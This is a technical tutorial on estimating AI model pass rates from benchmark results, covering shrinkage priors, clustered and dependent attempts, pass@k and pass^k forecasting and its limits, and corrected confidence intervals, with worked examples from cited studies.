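estimate = w × raw rate + (1 − w) × m(n), where w = s²(n) / (s²(n) + luck variance)

Here m(n) and s²(n) are the mean and variance of the true rates among tasks with n attempts. In the published version of Chen's simulations, conventional methods achieve 50% of the possible reduction in squared error in the worst case, while an earlier draft reported 40%. In a separate test of choosing neighbourhoods, the median improvement over the standard method was 2.6 times the standard method's own improvement over the raw estimates.

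Chen plots the estimates against their standard errors, but this needs changing for pass rates because a pass rate's estimated standard error depends on the rate itself and is zero at both 0 and 1. The plot would show an arch even if the number of attempts were unrelated to difficulty. Evaluators can avoid this by plotting raw rates against the number of attempts. If the tasks have only a few different numbers of attempts, fitting a separate beta prior for each number is enough.

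They should also repeat the plot within any groups they have separated. In the baseball data from Brown, at-bats accounted for 25% of the variance in the transformed averages among all players, 18% among nonpitchers and almost none among pitchers, so separating the two groups removed the problem only for pitchers.

A prior that depends on the number of attempts is appropriate when something other than the results, such as cost, determined that number. If the results determined it, the right choice is a common prior fitted by maximum likelihood. For example, if an evaluator retries each task until it passes, every task with one attempt has a raw rate of 1, and a prior fitted to those tasks alone would put their true rates at 1 too.

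### Related tasks

Tasks that share a repository, template or environment tend to have similar pass rates. If an agent can't build a project, it will probably fail every bug in it. A set of K tasks in clusters of c then provides about as much information about the average as

K / (1 + (c − 1)r)

independent tasks, where r is the correlation between results within a cluster. With 100 tasks in clusters of ten and a correlation of 0.3, that is only 27 tasks. The fitted prior is correspondingly less certain.

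An evaluator who doesn't know which tasks are related can look for clusters in the text of the prompts. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) does this by converting each prompt to an embedding and measuring clustering with the Hopkins statistic, which is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 for strong clusters. The 15 benchmarks or subsets tested scored from 0.609, for copyright prompts in a safety test, to 0.896, for world history questions.

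They then built a model that groups prompts with similar embeddings and gives each group a single pass rate with a uniform prior. The number of groups is unknown, so the model averages over many possible numbers, giving more weight to those that fit the results better. The overall score is the unweighted average of the groups' pass rates.

Llewellyn and colleagues tested the clustered model on four sets of prompts from Garak, a tool that probes language models for security weaknesses. They ran each set 25 times on two small language models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B. The clustered model reduced the average prediction error on held-out prompts by 4% to 73% compared with methods that ignored clustering. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

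Clustering also changed comparisons between the two models. On one type of attack, the raw success rates were 0.31 against Mamba and 0.21 against Pythia. With clustering, they were 0.26 and 0.24. When the researchers supplied the clusters by hand, the rates were 0.20 and 0.23, which reversed the order.

These results are good evidence that similar prompts have similar pass rates, at least in security tests, where test writers often produce many variations on one attack. They are weaker evidence about the size of the benefit elsewhere, because the researchers split the data so that each part contained prompts from every known cluster, and the held-out prompts were therefore usually similar to some used to fit the model. The new averages also give a cluster of 30 near-duplicates the same weight as a single unusual prompt, which is sensible for measuring a range of attacks but not for reporting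 the score on a fixed benchmark.

For the attack on Mamba, the interval narrowed from 0.22–0.40 to 0.24–0.28, even though clustering left fewer independent samples. The narrower interval describes the average over the benchmark's own clusters. It leaves out uncertainty about other kinds of attack, so it is too narrow for claims about attacks in general.

For shrinkage, the usual remedy is a model with an extra level: each task's rate varies around its cluster's average, and the cluster averages vary around the overall average. Small clusters then borrow from the whole benchmark, which separate priors would prevent. *HSPR* (2026), a method for estimating software agents' scores from partial runs, uses a simpler version in which all tasks in a group share one unknown rate. If earlier information predicts a rate p for the group, the prior is a beta distribution with mean p and strength

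κ / (p(1 − p))

where earlier models' results determine κ. With κ = 1 and a predicted rate of 0.5, the strength is 4. If the agent then passes six of the eight tasks tried in the group, the estimate for the untried ones is (2 + 6)/(4 + 8), or 0.67. The strength rises as p approaches 0 or 1, so predictions of very easy or very hard groups move less. Sharing one rate is a strong assumption for groups as broad as a whole repository, and a model that lets tasks vary within the group would be safer when there are repeated attempts.

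Ignoring clusters harms individual estimates less than it harms the estimate of uncertainty about the average. Chen notes that empirical Bayes fitted as if the units were independent still approximates the best rule that estimates each unit from its own result alone. However, it leaves out the information that related tasks could add.

### Attempts that are not independent

All these models assume that, given a task's true pass rate, one attempt has no effect on another. *Bank-World* states the condition explicitly for its own repeated-success scores, which require independent attempts with a fixed configuration. When attempts at the same task have a correlation of ρ, m attempts carry as much information as

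m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five attempts with a correlation of 0.25 are worth only 2.5.

Caching can cause the most extreme failure. Suppose 100 tasks all have a true pass rate of 0.5, and a cache returns the first response to each task five times. About half the tasks will show five passes and the rest none. The moment formula then gives a prior strength near 0 and gives each task's own data a weight near 1, when the correct weight is 0. The results look the same as those of a model that always passes half the tasks and always fails the others.

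Comparing transcripts can reveal cached responses. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of an agent at the same task normally diverge very early. For DeepSWE-preview with their own scaffold, the median first difference came at the fifth token (a word or part of one), and at the 56th even with the temperature set to zero. Two long transcripts that match word for word are therefore a strong sign of a cached response. Prompt caching, in which a provider reuses its computation on the input, is harmless because the model still generates a new response.

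An outage or a change of model version affects many tasks at once, so the scores of complete runs vary more than they should. With K tasks tried once per run, independent attempts would give run scores a standard deviation of

√(W/K)

where W is the average of p(1 − p). For the two SWE-bench agents, the fitted beta distributions imply standard deviations of 1.3 points for DeepSWE-preview and 1.1 for Devstral-2. The actual values over ten runs were 1.5 and 1.1. Ten runs determine a standard deviation only to within about a quarter, so neither agent shows any sign of a problem that affected whole runs.

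The order of attempts affects whether an evaluator can tell a hard task from a short outage. If all five attempts at a task run within the same minute, an outage makes the task look hard. Spreading the attempts over different days makes the outage show up as a bad day instead. Evaluators can keep the shuffled task order but work in blocks of perhaps 50 tasks, attempting every task in a block once before attempting any of them again. A run that stops early then still has several attempts at most of the tasks it reached. Recording the time, model version and benchmark version of each attempt lets evaluators trace a sudden change. Results from different versions shouldn't be pooled into one raw rate. For the C and Python task, pooling equal numbers of attempts from before and after the change would give 42.5%, which isn't the pass rate of either version.

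If some dependence remains, results from two separate days give a direct estimate of the right weight:

own-data weight = covariance of the two days' raw rates / variance of one day's raw rates

A fault confined to one day adds to the variance but not to the covariance. If the variance is 0.15 and the covariance is 0.09, the weight for one day's rates is 0.09/0.15 = 0.6, even though a beta-binomial fit to that day alone might give a different weight. This method fails if the cause persists across days, such as a cache that lasts all week.

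### A checklist of plots and tests

None of these checks can prove that tasks are exchangeable. With 20 tasks, most of the checks will miss even large problems. An evaluator who runs several tests at the 5% level should also expect an occasional false alarm. A plot that shows the size of a pattern is usually more useful than a p-value.

| Possible problem | Plot or test | Warning sign | Response |
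|---|---|---|---|
| Known differences between tasks | Plot raw rates against labels, expected length and earlier models' rates | A clear trend | Use separate priors or a regression |
| An exceptional task | Calculate how many results this extreme the fitted prior predicts | Far fewer than one | Report the raw rate, cap the movement and make fresh attempts |
| Wrong shape of prior | Compare the number of tasks at each pass count with the fitted number | Gaps larger than chance would explain | Try a zero-inflated or mixture prior |
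| Broken tasks | List tasks that every model fails or every model passes | Faulty tests, missing files or wrong reference answers | Repair or remove the task for all models |
| Attempts related to difficulty | Plot raw rates against the number of attempts | A slope | Let the prior depend on attempts, unless results determined their number |
| Related tasks | Compare the variance of cluster averages with that after shuffling the cluster labels | Larger than in 95% of shuffles | Add a cluster level to the model |
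| Cached responses | Compare transcripts of attempts at the same task | Long identical passages in the model's responses | Turn off the cache and rerun |
| Outages or version changes | Plot the pass rate over time and compare the spread of run scores with √(W/K) | A jump, or a much larger spread | Rerun the affected attempts with a fixed version |
| Other dependence between attempts | Repeat some tasks on another day | A covariance well below the fitted variance of true rates | Use the two-day weight |

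## Estimating success over repeated attempts

Some users can retry a failed task, while others need a model to succeed every time. Two metrics describe these situations. For a task with true pass rate p and k independent attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes, and pass^k is the probability that all k pass. A benchmark's score on either metric is the average over its tasks. Pass@k is useful when someone can recognise a correct answer, as with code that has tests. It also measures risk when a "pass" means an attacker got a harmful answer. Pass^k suits unattended work, such as processing refunds. Neither metric describes an agent that learns from its failed attempts, because its attempts aren't independent.

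### Why the average pass rate is not enough

In the earlier example, one model passes every task half the time, and the other always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest. Both have an average pass rate of 0.5, but the first has a pass@10 of 0.999 and a pass^10 of 0.001, while the second scores 0.5 on both. To calculate either metric for large k, an evaluator needs to know how the tasks' true pass rates are distributed, especially near 0 and 1.

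For k above 1, putting the average rate into the formulas gives the right answer only if every task has the same rate. Otherwise, it overstates pass@k and understates pass^k. The evaluator should therefore estimate the metric for each task first and then average the results, as Milletarì and Kundu advise.

They also give an example in which the three metrics changed by different amounts. Fine-tuning a model with reinforcement learning raised its average pass rate in all five business scenarios, by between 3.9 and 14.5 percentage points. The difference in pass@5 was not statistically significant, and pass@20 was almost the same for both versions, but pass^k improved more noticeably. Training had mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve.

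### Counting sets of attempts

If each task has at least k attempts, the evaluator can estimate both metrics without knowing the rate distribution. For a task with y passes in m attempts, the estimates are

pass@k estimate = 1 − C(m − y, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k estimate = C(y, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from m, and C(y, k) is zero if y is less than k. Milletarì and Kundu credit the first formula to a 2021 paper on code generation by Mark Chen and colleagues, and the second to τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark for agents that use tools.

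For example, 5 attempts with 3 passes form ten pairs. Three pairs contain two passes and one contains two failures, so the estimate is 0.3 for pass^2 and 0.9 for pass@2. The method is unbiased because all the attempts in any set of k pass with probability pᵏ, and averaging over sets doesn't change the expected value. The method works only when k is at most m, the number of attempts.

Different sets share attempts, which determines how noisy the estimate is. Milletarì and Kundu give its exact variance for pass^k:

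variance = Σ sᵣ × (p²ᵏ⁻ʳ − p²ᵏ), summed over r from 1 to k

Here sᵣ is the probability that two randomly chosen sets of k attempts share exactly r attempts. Replacing p with 1 − p gives the variance for pass@k.

For a task with a true pass rate of 0.6 and five attempts, the true pass^2 is 0.36 and the counting estimate has a standard error of 0.27. The plug-in estimate instead squares the raw pass rate. It averages 0.41, which is too high, but it varies less than the counting estimate. Its mean squared error on this task is 0.071, slightly below the counting estimate's 0.075.

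That advantage disappears when we average over many tasks, because averaging reduces the variance but not the bias. Over 100 such tasks, the plug-in average has a mean squared error of 0.0030, about four times that of the counting average. The counting estimate is therefore the better choice for a benchmark score when k is no larger than m.

### Plugging in raw or shrunken rates

When k is larger than m, the counting estimate doesn't exist, and the plug-in estimate, the obvious substitute, is least accurate. Suppose the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each task gets five attempts. Every number of passes from zero to five is then equally likely. The table shows three ways to estimate pass^10.

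| Passes out of 5 | Raw rate to the tenth power | Shrunken rate to the tenth power | Average of p¹⁰ over the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 0.107 | 0.035 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.214 | 0.375 |
| Average | 0.186 | 0.042 | 0.091 |

The true value is 1/11, or 0.091, about half the plug-in estimate. Nearly all of the error comes from tasks that passed all five runs. The plug-in method gives these tasks a 100% chance of passing ten more times, but their average chance is 37.5%. For pass@10, the plug-in estimate is 0.814 and the true value is 0.909, so the error is the same size but in the opposite direction.

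Shrinking the rates first doesn't solve the problem, because raising the shrunken rates to the tenth power gives 0.042, less than half the true value. A shrunken rate is the average of the plausible rates for a task, but pass^10 depends heavily on the highest of them. The evaluator has to raise each plausible rate to the tenth power before averaging, as in the last column.

### Closed forms under a beta prior

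With a beta prior, which the evaluator can fit as described earlier, this average has a simple formula. If true rates follow a Beta(a, b) distribution, then

pass^k = a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

1 − pass@k = b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt has the same result as all the previous ones. This chance rises with each attempt, since a run of failures makes it more likely that the task is hard.

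For the ten tasks used earlier to illustrate fitting, the method of moments gave a = 0.45 and b = 0.36. The formulas give these estimates:

| Method | pass@5 | pass^5 | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0.80 | 0.30 | – | – |
| Plug-in with raw rates | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Fitted beta | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.26 |

These formulas describe a new task drawn from the same distribution. For a task the model has already tried, the evaluator replaces a with a + y and b with b + m − y. A task with no passes in five attempts then has a 39% chance of at least one pass in the next ten. Treating its shrunken rate of 0.08 as exact would give 56%. To score a fixed benchmark, the evaluator averages these values across its tasks.

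For large k, the estimated share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts falls roughly in proportion to k⁻ᵃ. The parameter a describes how common very low pass rates are, so a small error in it can greatly change a forecast for many more attempts than were run.

### Forecasting 60 attempts from five

Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita tested such forecasts in *Few Trials, Many Metrics* on 104 groups of data, each pairing one model with one benchmark, with 80 recorded attempts per task. Eighty groups came from 20 open models on four mathematics competitions with 30 problems each. Another 20 came from five other competitions with 30 to 53 problems each, and four came from a set of 3,600 graduate-level questions, mostly in science.

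They used a few attempts per task to fit a beta distribution or a mixture of up to four. They compared the resulting estimates with the counting estimate from all 80 attempts. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, when they used five attempts per task to forecast results over 60 attempts.

| Benchmarks | pass@60, plug-in | pass@60, fitted | pass^60, plug-in | pass^60, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
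| Four competitions, 20 models | 12.3 | 4.6 | 17.0 | 5.8 |
| Five other competitions | 8.8 | 3.8 | 23.4 | 9.9 |
| Graduate-level questions | 17.9 | 1.6 | 14.5 | 1.8 |

The fitted distribution cut the error by more than half in every column. It did best on the graduate-level questions, probably because thousands of tasks determine the distribution much better than 30 do, though the models and difficulty also differed. To bring the average error for 60 attempts down to 3 points, the median group needed 15 attempts per task with the fitted distribution and 35 with the plug-in method. (That error combines pass^60 with the average of pass@1 through pass@60.)

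A forecast from 30 problems is still imprecise. On AIME 2025, the 95% intervals from five attempts per problem averaged 25 percentage points wide for pass@60 and 30 for pass^60. They contained the reference for all 20 models, but this is a weak test because the intervals include uncertainty from the choice of problems, while the reference used the same problems as the forecast.

Once the number of attempts, m, reached k, the counting estimate did better on every metric and dataset. Its average error for pass@k on the first four competitions was 0.9 points, compared with 1.7 for the fitted distribution. The comparison somewhat favours counting because the observed attempts were among the 80 in the reference, and with all 80 the counting error is zero by definition. But *Few Trials, Many Metrics* recommends counting when m is at least k, and this still seems right because counting is unbiased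 for any distribution of true rates.

### Forecasting a thousand attempts

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, tried to extrapolate much further, using about 1 to 100 attempts per problem to forecast pass@k for k up to 1,000. They checked the forecasts against 10,000 recorded attempts per problem. The problems came from programming contests, competition mathematics and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests on which a pass means the model complied.

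Researchers had usually estimated pass@k for small k, fitted a power law and extended it to larger k. Kazdan and colleagues point out that the estimates for different k aren't independent, because they come from the same attempts, and that they differ in precision. They add that the true curve may not follow a power law, or may follow one only at values of k beyond the data. In their tests, some of these forecasts exceeded 100%.

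Another earlier method sorted the raw pass rates into bins and fitted a beta distribution to the bin counts. It put too much weight on very low rates, so it consistently underestimated pass@k for large k. Kazdan and colleagues fitted the beta-binomial model directly to the passes and attempts by maximum likelihood. Their forecasts were the closest to the reference across the models and datasets, and for some models their mean squared error was less than a tenth of that of the alternatives.

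They also changed where the attempts went. Their method always tries the problem with the fewest passes so far, choosing the one with the fewest attempts if there is a tie. This makes sense because easy problems say little about pass@1000. If the true rates were known, the plug-in estimate would have the lowest variance when the attempts on each problem were proportional to

√( p(1 − p)²ᵏ⁻¹ )

which is largest when p = 1/(2k). For k = 1,000, a problem with a pass rate of 1 in 2,000 would get the most attempts. Maximum likelihood remains valid under this scheme, as it does for stopping rules that use only recorded results.

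In a simulation with 64 problems, evenly spread true pass rates and 256 attempts in total, adaptive sampling reduced the mean squared error of the beta-binomial forecast from 0.000017 to 0.000006. Both errors are tiny, partly because a beta distribution can match evenly spread rates exactly. On the real data, Kazdan and colleagues found it hard to separate the benefit of adaptive sampling from the benefit of the better fit.

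### Problems that a model never solves

A beta distribution can overestimate pass@k when some problems are impossible. In another simulation by Kazdan and colleagues, a model had a 30% chance of passing half the problems and no chance of passing the rest, so pass@k could never exceed 0.5. With few attempts on the impossible problems, the forecasts were too high because the fitted distribution gave those problems a small chance of success. A beta distribution with the same mean and variance as the true rates gives a pass@1000 of about 0.98 instead of 0.5.

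The zero-inflated prior described earlier allows for such problems. Verine and colleagues tested several priors on the coding benchmarks CodeContests, MBPP and HumanEval. They also studied a measure of whether more sampling is likely to help on a benchmark. How to interpret this measure depends on how well the fitted prior approximates the true rates.

Estimating each task from its own posterior also makes the forecast less dependent on the prior's shape. Kazdan and colleagues calculate pass@k from the fitted beta distribution alone, so even with unlimited attempts at every task, their forecast would approach the value for the best-fitting beta distribution, which may differ from the true value. Verine and colleagues use posterior predictions, which combine the prior with each task's results. With enough attempts on every task, those results outweigh a badly shaped prior.

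### What m attempts cannot determine

More tasks don't solve this problem either. Singh and Singh prove that m attempts per task reveal only the first m moments of the rate distribution, meaning the averages of p, p², and so on up to pᵐ. The probability of y passes in m attempts is the average over tasks of

C(m, y) × pʸ(1 − p)ᵐ⁻ʸ

If each task is attempted m times, the probability of a given number of passes depends only on powers of the task's pass rate p up to the m-th. Two distributions of pass rates with the same averages for those powers therefore produce the same distribution of pass counts, however many tasks an evaluator samples. Pass@k and pass^k depend on powers up to the k-th, so the distribution of pass counts determines them when k is at most m. Singh and Singh show that for every larger k, some pairs of pass-rate distributions produce the same distribution of pass counts but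 different values of pass@k.

With two attempts per task, different distributions of true pass rates can produce the same results. In one distribution, true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In another, half the tasks have a rate of 0.211 and half 0.789. Both have an average rate of 1/2 and an average squared rate of 1/3, so in both cases a third of tasks have no passes, a third have one and a third have two.

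| | Rates spread evenly | Half at 0.211, half at 0.789 |
|---|---|---|
| pass@2 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| pass@10 | 0.909 | 0.953 |
| Tasks unsolved after 10 attempts | 9.1% | 4.7% |
| Tasks unsolved after 100 attempts | 1.0% | about 2 in 100 billion |

A third attempt wouldn't help, because these two distributions also have the same average p³. A fourth would reveal only a small difference. The model would pass all four attempts on 20.0% of tasks in the first case and 19.4% in the second, and a test using the full pattern of counts would need roughly 1,100 tasks to tell them apart reliably.

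The same limit applies to flexible priors. A mixture of H beta distributions has 3H − 1 parameters, so five attempts per task can determine at most two components, as *Few Trials, Many Metrics* notes. An evaluator can still fit a more complicated mixture, but the data won't determine all of its parameters.

One exception is when two attempts at the same task never disagree, even over unlimited tasks. Every true rate must then be 0 or 1, and pass@k is the same for every k. Singh and Singh also point out that the theorem concerns tasks drawn from a wider pool. On a fixed list, each task has its own rate, which the distribution of that task's counts would determine. This helps little in practice, because the evaluator sees only one count per task.

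### How wide the range can be

Singh and Singh calculated what this means for two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 by working out which values of pass@1000 would be consistent with the results of 16 or 64 attempts per problem. They used a public dataset with 10,000 attempts per problem, which was also one of Kazdan and colleagues' sources. The problems came from MATH (competition mathematics), GSM8K (school-level word problems) and CodeContests (competitive programming).

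| Model and problems | pass@1000 from the full data | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 93.3% | 83.2–99.9% | 93.2–93.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 96.9% | 92.5–100.0% | 96.8–96.9% |
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 99.79% | 99.52–99.79% | 99.79% |
| Llama 3 70B, CodeContests | 28.7% | 22.5–49.7% | 28.7% |

The ranges assume that the evaluator knows the pattern of counts exactly, as if there were unlimited tasks. Each set has only 127 to 140 problems, so the real uncertainty would be larger.

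Singh and Singh report the results as failure rates, the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts, which makes the uncertainty look much greater. For the larger model on MATH, that share could be anywhere from 0.003% to 7.6%, a factor of about 2,600. Both descriptions are correct. For this model, 16 attempts may be enough to estimate pass@1000 to within several points, but they are too few to estimate how many problems will remain unsolved.

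Problems with pass rates between about 1/k and 1/m cause much of the difficulty, because a model rarely passes them in m attempts but may well pass them in k. Having many of them is a warning sign, but their number alone doesn't determine how uncertain the estimate is. When Singh and Singh changed only the easy problems in a synthetic test, the relative width of the range from 16 attempts varied by a factor of 28.

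### When the beta forecast fails

Singh and Singh also fitted a beta-binomial model to the results of 64 attempts per problem. The table compares the model's forecasts with the failure rates from the full data.

| Model and problems | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts (95% interval) | Beta-binomial forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 6.6% (6.0–7.1%) | 8.7% |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 3.0% (2.7–3.4%) | 4.3% |
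| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 0.21% (0.09–0.38%) | 0.001% |
| Llama 3 70B, CodeContests | 68.1% (67.0–69.1%) | 72.3% |

These reference values differ slightly from the earlier ones because they use Jeffreys smoothing, which adds half a pass and half a failure to each problem's 10,000 results. A problem with no passes then has an estimated rate of about 1 in 20,000 instead of zero. This matters on CodeContests, where 87 of the 140 problems had no passes. Without smoothing, 71.3% of the problems count as unsolved, and the forecast of 72.3% looks much more accurate than it does in the table.

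On GSM8K, the forecast understated failure by a factor of more than 85 relative to the lower end of the interval, and about 210 relative to the middle estimate. Smoothing hardly affects the reference here because every problem had at least one pass. The error came from a single problem that the model passed 13 times in 10,000 attempts. The model passed each of the other 126 problems more than 20% of the time, and a beta distribution that fits those problems gives almost no probability to one so much harder.

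Measured in points of pass@1000, however, the GSM8K forecast was off by only 0.2, and the other three were off by 1.3 to 4.2. So these results don't contradict the good performance that Kazdan and colleagues found, since they scored forecasts by squared error in pass@k. The 85-fold error matters to someone who cares about the rare failures themselves. For 100,000 new problems like these, the forecast implies about one unsolved problem after 1,000 attempts each, while the full data imply about 210. (The second figure is also very uncertain, because it rests on one problem.)

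Forecasts for a few times as many attempts as the evaluator made are reasonably well supported, at least for mathematics, science and coding problems like those tested. Extrapolating 12-fold, from five attempts to 60, gave average errors of about 2 to 10 points. Forecasts of very rare outcomes depend mainly on the assumed shape of the prior. Singh and Singh recommend separately reporting direct estimates, ranges that don't assume a shape for the prior, and model-based forecasts, so that readers don't mistake one for another.

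An evaluator can partly check a forecast by holding back some attempts. With ten attempts per task, for example, a model fitted to five of them should predict the counting estimate of pass@10 computed from all ten. Passing this check is good evidence for the model's forecast of pass@20 but not of pass@1000, because distributions that agree on ten attempts can still differ on a thousand.

When forecasting success over many more attempts than have been run on a fixed benchmark, it is often better to run extra attempts on the tasks the model has never passed. In the GSM8K example, 64 attempts at each of 127 problems make 8,128 in total, and the hard problem would probably be the only one without a pass. Another 1,000 attempts at that problem would increase the total by about an eighth and have a 73% chance of producing at least one pass. Running all 127 problems 1,000 times would take 127,000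 attempts.

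## Intervals, validation and comparisons between models

The fitted prior affects both the shrunken pass rate and the width of its interval. The usual interval formula treats the prior as known, but the evaluator has estimated it from the same results, sometimes from only a handful of categories, so the interval can be far too narrow.

### Why the simple interval is too narrow

In the earlier example of eight categories with ten questions each, the method of moments gave a mean of 0.65 and a prior strength of 68. For the category with 4 correct answers out of 10, the posterior is Beta(48.2, 29.8), with a mean of 0.62. The variance of a beta distribution is its mean times one minus its mean, divided by a + b + 1, so

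posterior standard deviation = √(0.618 × 0.382 / 79) = 0.055

The raw rate has a standard error of 0.155. The 95% posterior interval runs from 0.51 to 0.72, about as narrow as if the category had 78 questions instead of ten.

The interval would be right if the prior strength were 68, but eight categories are hardly enough to establish that. The table shows how probable the results are under five prior strengths, compared with an infinite prior strength, with the mean held at 0.65. The last two columns are for the category with 4 passes out of 10.

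| Prior strength | Relative likelihood | Estimate | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.109 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.089 |
| 68 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.055 |
| Infinite | 1 | 0.65 | 0 |

The results are about twice as probable under an infinite prior strength as under a strength of 10, which is very weak evidence for the infinite value. Yet a maximum-likelihood fit would select it and give every category a rate of 0.65 with no uncertainty, even though the mean itself has a standard error of about 0.06.

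This problem shrinks as the number of units grows. With several hundred tasks, the results determine the mean and strength well, and the main remaining worry is whether the true rates follow a beta distribution.

### Averaging over possible priors

Full hierarchical Bayes gives the mean and the prior strength their own prior distributions, then averages over their plausible values. A crude version uses just the five strengths in the table, treats them as equally plausible beforehand, and weights them by their likelihoods. The averaged estimate for the category is 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.09 and a 95% interval from about 0.38 to 0.72. Most of the extra width is at the lower end, because a weaker prior would leave the estimate closer to the raw 0.40.

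Software does this with continuous distributions and more levels. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present *HiBayES*, a framework and package from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models to evaluation results, which can have attempts grouped within tasks and tasks within domains. Pilditch's optstop, for example, models the log-odds of the tasks' true rates, ln(p/(1 − p)), as normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The prior for μ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, and the prior for σ is exponential with mean 1. Pilditch chose this model over the beta-binomial because it was computationally more reliable in simulations.

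Intervals are still wide when there are few units. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomised 153 novices to work with or without AI models on five laboratory tasks. They used cross-validation to choose a hierarchical model, which estimated that AI access would multiply the success rate on a new task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The other statistical models they tried gave similar pooled estimates but different estimates for individual tasks. An evaluator with five or eight categories should expect the same, and should refit with a different prior on the spread to see which conclusions change.

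### Three other corrections

Carl Morris, who analysed the 1970 batting averages with Efron, derived a correction that needs no simulation. Dimmery, Bakshy and Sekhon (2019), in *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments*, use a version for the James-Stein estimator. With own-data weight w, luck variance σ² and K units,

variance = wσ² + (1 − w)σ²/K + 2(1 − w)²(raw rate − mean)²/(K − 3)

The first term is the usual posterior variance. The second covers uncertainty about the mean, and the third covers uncertainty about the weight. (Their printed formula has the total squared spread of the units where σ² appears in the second term. That would make the term far too large, and Morris's version has σ².)

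James-Stein puts a weight of about 0.38 on each of the eight categories' own data. For the category with 4 passes out of 10, the estimate is 0.56 and the three variance terms are 0.0085, 0.0017 and 0.0097. The square root of their sum is a standard deviation of 0.14, almost as large as the raw standard error. The third term, which accounts for uncertainty about the weight, is largest for the categories that shrinkage moves furthest. It nearly vanishes for a category with 7 passes out of 10, where the standard deviation is 0.10.

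Morris's intervals still assume that the true rates are normally distributed. Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2022), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, drop that assumption. They centre the interval on the usual shrunken estimate and widen it enough to give the stated coverage whatever the distribution of true rates.

In the extreme case where the own-data weight is close to zero, every estimate is near the mean, and the simple interval extends 1.96 standard deviations of the true rates to either side. It covers 95% of the rates if they are normally distributed, but for an arbitrary distribution Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only 1 − 1/1.96², or 74%. Guaranteeing 95% from the variance alone would require extending the interval 4.47 standard deviations to either side. Armstrong and colleagues also use the heaviness of the distribution's tails, so their intervals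 stay close to the simple ones in length when the true values are normal. Their method assumes normal errors and enough units to estimate the spread well, so it suits 60 categories of 50 questions much better than eight categories of ten.

A parametric bootstrap imitates the whole procedure:

1. Draw a new true rate for every category from the fitted prior.
2. Simulate passes and failures from those rates.
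3. Refit the prior to the simulated results and recompute the shrunken rates.
4. Record how far each one falls from its simulated true rate.
5. Repeat a few thousand times, and set the interval's width from the recorded errors.

The bootstrap includes the uncertainty from fitting the prior, but it simulates from the fitted strength, so any error in that strength affects the results. With a strength of 68, nearly half the simulated runs of eight categories would show no more spread than chance would produce. If the fitted strength is infinite, every simulated category has the same true rate, and the bootstrap can't detect differences among the real rates.

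Evaluators can instead use a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of related results. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares this method with hierarchical Bayesian models. The bootstrap's point estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

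With fewer than about 20 categories, full hierarchical Bayes seems best, since it is the only one of these methods to account for prior strengths far from the fitted one. With hundreds of tasks, the simple posterior interval is usually adequate if the beta distribution fits.

### Average coverage and the exceptional category

If the true values are fixed, the coverage guarantee in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* applies to the average across units. With 20 categories, 95% average coverage could mean that each interval contains its true rate 95% of the time, or that 19 intervals always do and the twentieth never does.

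The second case arises in the earlier chemistry example, where the true rate is 0.85 and the prediction is 0.55. Even if the model answers all ten questions correctly, the 95% interval reaches only about 0.77, so it never contains the true rate.

Dimmery and colleagues measured coverage for each version separately in simulations based on 17 Facebook experiments, each comparing 3 to 72 versions of a message. They treated the observed results as the truth and drew new samples a fifth of the size. With the corrected variance, coverage was above 95% for 60% of the versions and at least 90% for nine tenths of them. It was lowest for the most extreme versions, which people running such experiments usually care about most.

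Kawano and colleagues report average coverage of 93% to 95% for all their methods in the test on phi-4's 34 task types. That is good evidence that the intervals are reliable overall, but it can't rule out poor coverage for one unusual task type.

### Intervals from a category's own results

When one category matters a great deal, the evaluator should also report an interval that borrows nothing. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, presents evalstats, a Python package that chooses frequentist methods for small evaluations. For a pass rate it uses the Wilson interval. With raw rate p̂, n questions and z = 1.96, the interval is

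( p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% Wilson interval is centred on the pass rate after adding roughly two passes and two failures, which pulls the centre toward 0.5. Unlike the usual normal-approximation interval, it stays between 0 and 1 and never has zero width. After five failures in five attempts, it runs from 0 to 0.43.

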